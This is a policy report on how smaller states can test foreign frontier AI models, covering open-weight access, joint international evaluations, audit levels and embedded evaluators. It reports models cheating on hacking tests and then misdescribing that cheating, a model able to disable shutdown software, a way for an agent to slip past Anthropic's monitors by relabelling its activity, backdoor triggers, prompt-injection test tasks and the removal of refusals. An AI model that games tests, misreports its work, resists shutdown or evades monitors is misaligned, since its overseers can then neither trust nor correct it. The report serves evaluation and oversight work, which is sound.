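Anthropic added that requests for advice on who or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. At that rate, a representative sample of 3,000 conversations has about a three-in-four chance of containing no such request. A government that cares how a model handles a rare but important subject therefore has to test that subject specifically.

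### What outside tests can't settle

The clearest gap is in testing for abilities that a model's safeguards hide. CAISI measured the hacking skills of leading American models using versions with the outer safeguards switched off. A state that has access only to the public versions can't run this test.

Black-box tests can find bad tendencies that occur often enough. In July 2026, UK AISI published how often five models cheated on its hacking tests, for example by searching the web for answers or getting around the limits of the test environment. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, based on 475 runs per model. A ministry that built its own simulated tasks could record the same kind of behaviour, because it would have a log of everything the model did.

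Asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace reading the log. When UK AISI asked the models afterwards, their answers described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

A Chinese AI safety group reported that, in tests, DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, although its safety controls were stronger than those of earlier versions (AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026)).

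However, these tests can't establish how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that even full access to the weights and training logs doesn't solve this problem. Rost compares systems of governance and doesn't test this claim experimentally, so he may be too pessimistic about future methods. But UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra support his argument to some extent, because reading the model's raw reasoning didn't settle how much its suspicions of being tested had affected its behaviour.

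Importing states are even less able to check claims about training or about use inside the company. They cannot find out by prompting a model whether the developer removed dangerous biology papers from the training data, or whether its staff let an agent run overnight with access to the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues point out that published information rarely settles such questions either, and may not show whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

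One proposal sets out four levels of confidence for audits of AI companies. At the first, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. As of January 2026, the top two levels weren't yet feasible for anyone, so an importing state couldn't have reached complete certainty even if it had persuaded a developer to give it access.

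### What open weights make possible

With an open-weight model, a state has white-box access and can run as many tests as its computers allow. CAISI notes that people can also edit such a model so that it stops refusing requests, a technique called "abliteration". This is dangerous if misused, but a safety institute could use it to make its own helpful-only version. CAISI didn't make one for GLM-5.2, so its results may understate what the model can do without refusals.

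Downloading the model also prevents unannounced updates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers can't change or withdraw a model that someone else is running. If the ministry runs its chatbot on its own copy, its 300,000 answers remain valid until the ministry changes something or citizens start asking different questions.

To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented servers with powerful Nvidia chips. The testers chose a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to use the same one for its customers. They repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results, which made a setup error unlikely.

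CAISI cautions that the same tests might give different results through Z.ai's own API, especially tests of security and safeguards. The voting dispute raised the same issue in reverse. A state can learn a lot about its own copy of a model by testing it, but its citizens may use a Chinese company's app, which could have extra filters or a newer version of the model.

The tests can be cheap to run. At advertised prices, one attempt at UK AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts with DeepSeek's model would cost about $12, although a state that rents its own servers may pay more.

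A state may have to wait for the weights, though. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay is short and could reduce misuse, but it means that even an open-weight model can be in use before outsiders can examine it properly.

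### How far open models lag behind

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimate comes from finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a newer open one and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. On the 20-hour simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

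DeepSeek's model did worse than that on the long attack. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking when it came out. The four-to-seven-month range therefore applies to the best open model on each kind of test, and others can be further behind.

The short tasks had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which is low enough to stop some attempts that would have succeeded. But when UK AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, each open model still matched the same closed models. UK AISI puts less weight on the long attacks because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

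The gap seems to have stayed about the same since then. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed UK AISI's hardest network.

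This gives importing states an indirect way to learn about closed models. If an open model can break into a simulated company network today, the best closed models could probably do so about half a year ago. States also get a warning that whatever a closed model can do now may be available to anyone within months, without reliable safeguards. But the estimate covers only hacking. It doesn't show how far open models lag in biology or what the newest closed models can do now.

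### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American centre, has published a series of tests that other countries can use. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five subjects (CAISI, 2026). In July it put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four months behind at hacking, which matches UK AISI's result on short tasks.

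To combine many tests into one figure, CAISI gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two scores. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. For GLM-5.2, CAISI calculated the overall scores from 35 models' results on 15 benchmarks.

The separate results are more useful to a country that wants to know what a model is good for:

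| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Fixing real software bugs (public test) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public test) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

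Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI gave the model a private programming test, whose answers it couldn't have learned from the internet, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. This shows that outsiders can check a developer's claim without its help, but CAISI needed an unpublished test to do it. A state with only public benchmarks would have found less reason to doubt Z.ai.

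Z.ai published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so outside tests were especially valuable for those subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a similar contrast between GLM-5.2's abilities and its safety.

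Testing a model is harder before its weights are released. When UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, also in July, Moonshot had released the model but not yet the weights. They ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall hacking score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than the scores for other models.

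Even so, they found that Kimi K3 could complete the 20-hour network attack, though it did so in only one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In the browser tests, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target, while the best models did so in about half of the tests. Its one complete network attack shows that it can attack a small, poorly defended network by itself once it has a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could beat a well-run security team.

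Other countries can use these findings directly, since the open-weight models are the same everywhere. But they may not be able to count on new findings, because by November the American centre had stopped publishing its research. American testers also had less reason to check how well Chinese models handle Swahili or Kenyan tax law.

### What remains hard even with the weights

The weights are billions of numbers, with no list of rules that a tester could read, so a tester can have the weights and still not understand them.

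Backdoors are hard to find by testing. Suppose someone trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular five-token phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible phrases, and testing a billion every second would take about 300 million years. The ministry's random sample won't help either, because ordinary citizens may never type the phrase.

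Testers with the weights can search more cleverly, by calculating which changes to a prompt make insecure code more likely or by looking for unusual activity inside the model. But they need some idea of what they are looking for. A search for insecure code won't necessarily find a trigger that makes the model give bad medical advice. A trigger may also depend on a date or a combination of circumstances instead of a phrase. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor.

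The weights also come without the training data, which might have revealed that someone had planted examples of the phrase. Some developers describe their data in general terms, but an importing state usually can't check the description. It could train the model further on clean data to try to remove a backdoor, but without knowing the trigger it couldn't reliably tell whether that had worked.

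## What have joint tests and shared tools given smaller states?

Ten members of an international network of safety institutes have tested AI models together in three published exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that eight of the ten have run models themselves in at least one exercise. The other two, Canada and Kenya, have translated questions, marked answers and analysed results while other members ran the models. The network has also produced free test questions and guidance that any state can use.

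### The network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names. The American centre hosted the talks, and NIST, its parent agency, wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in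 the network.

In 2026 the members mostly wrote guidance. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025. In February, UK AISI summarised what the members had and hadn't agreed on. For example, they agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but hadn't settled how. In July the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, which is for third-party evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

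Several members also published their own answers to the open questions. France's answer is the most useful for a small team. It advises testers to work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with cheap tests.

### The pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public benchmarks that were already too easy for the best models, because they wanted to compare methods. These are their scores, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

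| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The three teams' first results in mathematics differed by up to 6.5 points, although all had given the model eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. A country testing alone would have had little reason to doubt the 89.9% score.

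The Americans' reading comprehension score was more than nine points above Britain's, and the gap was partly deliberate. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions.

Only the Americans ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

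### The second exercise: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Network members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

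They translated more than 6,000 prompts, including requests for help with crimes and attempts to trick a model into revealing a password. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan repeated the Japanese tests, and Australia repeated the Mandarin tests. A third model marked the answers, and people who knew each language checked its marks.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of two models tested, one gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, by 10 to 15 points at most.

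Some individual results were weaker than these averages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. South Korea's team looked at 127 attacks that had different outcomes in Korean and English. Of these, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. On privacy, though, models did worse in English than in other languages, so English results aren't always a model's best.

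The marking model disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Its most common error was accepting answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. Kenya's team found that it also missed a plain refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). A ministry that relies on a model to mark thousands of answers therefore needs fluent speakers to check a sample in every language.

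The results come from one run per language, and most languages had only a few human graders. Some prompts were close translations that kept foreign names and references, which may have made them less realistic.

### The third exercise: AI agents

In July 2025 the network published tests of AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks, and Britain led the work on hacking.

To test for fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for help with a crime. Others were innocent requests that required the model to read a file or website containing a malicious instruction. A third group left out important information, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a message.

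*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, but also by refusing an innocent request or being unable to get its tools to work. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in such a technical failure.

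A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. Canada's team found that the smaller model scored eight points higher at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English. But the model seemed to be worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and it often started harmful tasks that it couldn't finish. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, so a government that gets a reassuring result in its own language should repeat the test when a better model comes out.

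Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Some of the tasks mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service widely used in Kenya. In Kiswahili, the smaller model refused none of the 29 openly malicious requests for sensitive information, and the larger one refused six. The larger model also shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

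Two other models marked the agents' work, and in Kiswahili they disagreed with the human markers about 40% of the time. In the second exercise, the figure had been 5% or less. The two exercises used different marking models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but judging a series of actions is harder than judging a single answer. In one task, the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the marking models classified the request as innocent.

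#### What the hacking tests showed

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 public hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

Faulty tests affected the results more than most of the settings the teams varied. The instructions for one task referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. On the easier of the two benchmarks, a search of the logs found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The agents could still have solved those tasks in other ways, but the scores probably understate their ability.

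Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did matter for one model. The paper's detailed results show that raising it hurt Model E, but the closing advice names Model F, so a tester who read only the advice would adjust the wrong model.

Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and in UK AISI's 2026 tests it did not.

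### Inspect and other free tools

By May 2024, UK AISI had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a method of scoring. The software sends the tasks to the model, can run an agent's commands in an isolated environment, and records each step. A tester can swap in a new model without changing the rest of the test, and another country can repeat the test.

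The three institutes in the pilot used both Inspect and Moonshot, Singapore's free equivalent. In the third exercise, the teams that tested hacking converted the models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard format. They also used a version of one benchmark that the American centre had published.

Inspect saves a new institute from writing its own testing software, but the institute still needs computing power, which can be fairly cheap for tests of released models. If every attempt at the 119 hacking tasks had used its full 2.5 million tokens, testing one model would have taken about 3 billion tokens. At $1.20 per million, close to the highest price in UK AISI's later tests, that comes to about $3,600.

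Trained staff are harder to replace. Inspect would run the task with the wrong file name and record four failures, and someone would have to read the logs to find out why. Tests in other languages take even more work. For the third exercise, the members translated about 1,000 tools as well as the tasks, and names in the tasks had to match those in the tools' code. Farsi was especially awkward to check because it runs right to left and the surrounding code runs left to right.

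Inspect also can't get a tester into a closed model, because it works only with whatever access the developer allows.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues examined who controls AI evaluation in Africa, using a framework they call PAAI:

- **Power:** who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computers, data, money and models.
- **Access:** on what terms the evaluators can use those resources, and for how long.
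- **Adequacy:** whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system.
- **Independence:** whether the evaluators can choose, run, publish and continue their tests without anyone else's approval.

They applied the framework to twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 and sorted them by who held the two kinds of power.

| Arrangement | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the resources | Projects |
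|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Wholly or mostly outsiders | Outsiders | Kenya's part in the second and third joint tests; two medical studies led from the United States and Spain |
| Dependent innovation | Africans | Outsiders, or the project used none | Three language benchmarks from Masakhane, a network of African researchers; a Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark; a Rwandan review of AI in universities |
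| Constrained independence | Africans | Africans, wholly or partly | Sunbird AI; Lelapa AI; SAfriSenti |

Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied how much recorded speech a model needs to learn Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A grant from the Hewlett Foundation paid for about 20 hours on powerful chips. Lelapa AI, in South Africa, trained a small language model called InkubaLM and tested it on six tasks, using eight chips that Microsoft provided free. The SAfriSenti team, from South African universities, collected over 115,000 tweets in five languages and tested how well models recognised the feelings in them. It had no special funding and relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

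Masakhane had less control over its resources. It translated science and truthfulness questions into six African languages for the Uhura benchmark, then tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several co-authors. Masakhane published the results independently, but the companies could have ended the work by withdrawing access.

Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti earned a "high" rating for independence. Both tested fairly small models on speech or short texts, which required no developer's permission and posed little danger. They show that African teams can design and run rigorous evaluations, but testing whether a frontier model can help make a biological weapon is much harder.

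In the study led from Spain, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans, and a team in Barcelona analysed them. The analysis ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so a lack of computing power wasn't always what kept African institutions out. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African sites lacked the expertise, institutional support and authority to do the analysis themselves.

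The label "extractive" seems harsh for Kenya's part in the joint tests, since Kenyan staff wrote tasks and analysis and are listed as co-authors. Adan and colleagues themselves point out that it is impossible to tell from public documents whether Kenya chose its role or had no alternative.

### Does project funding build lasting capacity?

Adan and colleagues argue that grants and free credits don't provide lasting capacity for testing. They run out when a project ends, but someone has to test each new version of a model. None of the twelve projects had all three of the following: documented computing of its own, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but no documented computing.

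The argument is convincing about computing. IrokoBench, another Masakhane benchmark, relied on five short-term sources of support, and none came with a promise of support for testing the next generation of models.

It is weaker about skills. Masakhane produced three substantial benchmarks with short-term support, so its members' expertise evidently outlasted individual projects. Judging by the contributor lists, the same four people also seem to have represented Kenya in both the second and third exercises. They marked answers in the second and wrote new tasks in the third.

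The study also can't show how much difference secure long-term funding for computing would make, because it includes no African evaluator with such funding to compare these projects with. Kenya's institute comes closest to having lasting support, but there is no record of it running a model in the joint tests.

Adan and colleagues' project ratings make short-term grants look better than their argument implies. They count a grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, so they can rate Sunbird as highly independent even though its work depends on a grant renewal.

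METR has used donations to pay for a permanent staff, which suggests that donations can build lasting capacity if they support an organisation instead of a single study. The purpose and length of the funding probably matter more than whether it is a grant.

### Which countries can test on their own?

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises:

| Member | Exercises it helped lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
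|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Britain, Singapore and the United States could already run tests when the network began, so they didn't gain that ability from it. Among the other members, France offers some of the clearest evidence that it can test alone. It rewrote the instructions for the marking models and ran the whole fraud and leakage benchmark on a model it hosted itself. South Korea compared models of different sizes and ran each test five times.

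Australia ran models in both of the later exercises but had help from three research bodies and two companies, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. Japan and the EU AI Office also ran their own tests. All five could therefore test released models on at least a small scale, though they may have had the skills before they joined.

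Canada is wealthy but has no recorded model runs, so money alone doesn't explain the division of work. Canada may have preferred to concentrate on languages.

Kenya helped shape the third exercise by bringing in its own fraud risks, but there is no public evidence that it can run such a test alone. Adan and colleagues say the records give Kenya no right to repeat the tests. This matters less for the second exercise, because Singapore published the questions and measures through Moonshot. Kenya, or a country outside the network, could run the Kiswahili questions on a new open-weight model with an engineer and a rented server.

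Countries outside the network had no say in what it tested. The third exercise included Hindi and Telugu, although no Indian institute is a member, and these were among the languages in which the marking models were least reliable.

Membership also doesn't entitle a country to access closed models. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, although Britain was the network's coordinator at the time.

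## How could the capacity be spread more widely?

No current proposal would let an importing state examine a closed frontier model as thoroughly as its developer can. Most would let the state rely on someone more trustworthy than the developer, or check more of what happens within its borders.

| Proposal | What an importing state could check | What it would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private audits under public oversight | Whether an independent auditor had confirmed a developer's specific claims | The auditor and, in the lighter audits, the developer's documents |
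| Evaluators inside developers | Whether outsiders had examined training and internal use, and what they concluded | The evaluators, and whatever the developer redacts |
| National self-sufficiency | Models that the state trains or hosts itself | Every foreign closed model |
| Shared institutes and recognition of results | Open-weight models in depth; closed models after release | Its partners' work |
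| Test conditions in public contracts | The system that the government buys | The developer's other models and its internal use of AI |
| Rules for deployment | How a system performs in a local bank or hospital | What the underlying model could do elsewhere |

### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check frontier AI developers' safety claims, and a public body to check the auditors. This would be similar to financial auditing, in which an auditor reads a company's confidential accounts and publishes a conclusion that investors can use without seeing the accounts. A small country could then use the results of AI audits without employing any testers, as long as it knew how far to trust each audit.

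To make that clear, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | When feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, its written reasoning, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
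| AAL-2 | Months | Also grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing records and staff interviews | Careless testing, cherry-picked results, and policies that staff don't follow | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything in the company | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
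| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and the last two assumed that significant investment would begin soon. The costs are very uncertain.

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The company could still have a riskier system it never mentioned. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, asks staff how they make decisions in practice, and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers use.

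An AAL-3 auditor follows big decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, several teams with no ties to one another inspect the company, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal computing the company hasn't accounted for. Brundage and colleagues think this level may be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China, since neither would trust the other's claims.

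AAL-1 audits are feasible now, and AAL-2 audits look within reach. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic already resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length and access to staff, but it covered one question rather than the whole company. There is no public record of an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

#### Who would pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues argue that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors led to rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that money for AI audits could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI for high-stakes work, or an industry-wide levy. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well each works. But at AAL-3, they say the money must come from someone other than the audited company.

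Insurers want accurate answers because they pay for mistakes, but they care mainly about losses they have agreed to cover, so a levy seems better suited to catastrophic risks. Auditing five developers at AAL-2 would cost about $5 million in total at the estimated minimum price, or half the American testing centre's annual budget.

#### Who would check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues model the public body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. An AI version would accredit auditors, perhaps have a second auditor repeat some of their work, and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove its board members. A seat on the board would give a country with no developers of its own, such as Chile, some control over the auditors.

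The main objection is that hardly any of this exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework for explaining how the new rules would override other laws in far more detail than the tests, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Policymakers would have to build much of what was missing.

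Governments could require developers to hire auditors before there are enough good ones. Illinois has already passed a law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules. If demand for audits exceeds supply, auditors may rush and produce shallow reports.

Brundage and colleagues accept this risk and propose starting with AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the leading companies. They think auditors could probably cover the lower levels broadly if they recruited from big professional firms and universities. Graduate students and professors already have many of the technical skills, and some would welcome the extra income. This plan is plausible for AAL-1, where one small team can do the work in weeks. AAL-2 also requires people who can tell when a company's records are inconsistent, a skill few academics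 have practised.

An importing state would normally receive a public summary of the audit's scope, level and conclusions. It could learn, for example, that an accredited auditor had successfully repeated a developer's bioweapons tests. It could probably read the full report only if its regulator were one of those entitled to a copy.

### Evaluators inside the developers

Developers change their models, monitoring and internal tools so often that an audit can soon be out of date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends that evaluators work in the developer's offices on an ongoing basis, with roughly the same access as the developer's own risk-assessment staff or senior alignment researchers.

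METR, for example, found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring this way during a three-week test at the company. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could avoid them by changing a single setting to give its activity a different label. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

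Embedded evaluators can also study a model while it is still in training. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can later learn to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, so someone who tests only the finished version may find no trace of them.

Short visits are less useful. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but stayed for six. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

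#### From a voluntary promise to a law

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical tests for frontier models. The same month, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the results.

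In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is a looser promise.

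On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law based on five principles:

- compulsory risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a slower pace of frontier development.

Amodei has a commercial interest in such a law because it would make competitors bear costs that Anthropic has already accepted. The law would also fix the biggest weakness of the current arrangement, that a developer can end it. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, but that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may try to pass some. They might still face opposition from the White House.

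#### Would embedded evaluators be a real check?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has the state's authority, while METR has only the authority Anthropic gives it. He also thinks the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

That suspicion is hard to reconcile with METR's public disagreements with Anthropic, but the point about authority is right. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that serious concerns should go first to a senior employee, then to the board and, if the company still fails to act, to a government body. Going to the government body would help only if it could act on the concerns.

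Redaction, which limited what METR could publish from its autumn assessment, is harder to solve. The embedded-assessments paper recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly, with narrow redaction rights that don't allow findings to be removed merely because they are unfavourable. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator that a redaction was justified.

Developers also object that embedded evaluators could overhear trade secrets and that a court could order disclosure of what the evaluators had written. A court ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Company laptops, separate workspaces and limits on what evaluators take home would reduce the risk to trade secrets, as would a waiting period before evaluators could join a competitor. With strict enough rules, evaluators might leak less than the company's own staff, who may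 be able to go straight to a rival.

For importing states, the bigger problem is that embedding evaluators at developers strengthens evaluation capacity without spreading it to more countries. Teams of six at ten developers would take 60 people from a field of a few hundred, and most of them would work in California. Export controls may also stop foreign nationals from seeing some of the information, so another country might be unable to send its own evaluator. It would then have to rely on the public reports. From these it could learn whether a developer's monitors work or whether staff follow the rules for releasing a model, neither of which it can test from outside.

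### National self-sufficiency

A state that relies on foreign evaluators as well as foreign models can lose access to both. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey (2026), argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national defence against hackers. The American order in June 2026 showed that another government can withdraw this access within days, even from its allies. A country with its own frontier model could examine the weights, the training data and the developer's records whenever it liked.

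Cost is the obvious objection. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year. A state that matched the leaders today would need to spend 8 to 43 times as much to match them three years from now. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI.

Woodward and Rogoyski agree that nearly all states should give up on training frontier models at the leaders' pace. They think a state can still control where it runs models, how it uses them and who handles its data. They recommend combining several measures:

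- agreements that guarantee access to foreign models
- domestic computers to run models on
- open-weight models as a fallback
- shared regional capability
- long-term investment in skilled people
- better basic cybersecurity.

For testing, computers that can run open-weight models are also a much better investment than a national model. They would allow white-box tests at a far lower price. Building a national model would make its engineers better evaluators, but the state would learn little from it about the foreign models its citizens use.

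Open-weight models are a less secure fallback than they appear, because a government can pressure developers to stop publishing weights or pressure other countries to stop using them. Woodward and Rogoyski find that these models are both more capable and more exposed to political pressure than people commonly assume. A state can keep the models it has already downloaded, but if new releases stopped, its copies would fall further behind closed models every month.

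An agreement that guarantees access would be more useful for testing if it covered unreleased and helpful-only versions of models. Few small countries could negotiate such access alone.

### Sharing the work between states

Six governments could share one testing institute. Twelve testers at UK AISI's top rate would cost $2.1 million a year in salaries, or $350,000 per government. The governments would need only one secure facility and would stop competing with one another for the same few specialists. The institute could run the expensive tests of open-weight models, and each member could add questions in its own languages and about its own laws.

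The EU AI Office is the nearest existing example of a testing body shared by several countries. A new institute could avoid the Office's recruitment problems by hiring on merit, paying market salaries and giving each member country a vote on what to test instead of a quota of jobs.

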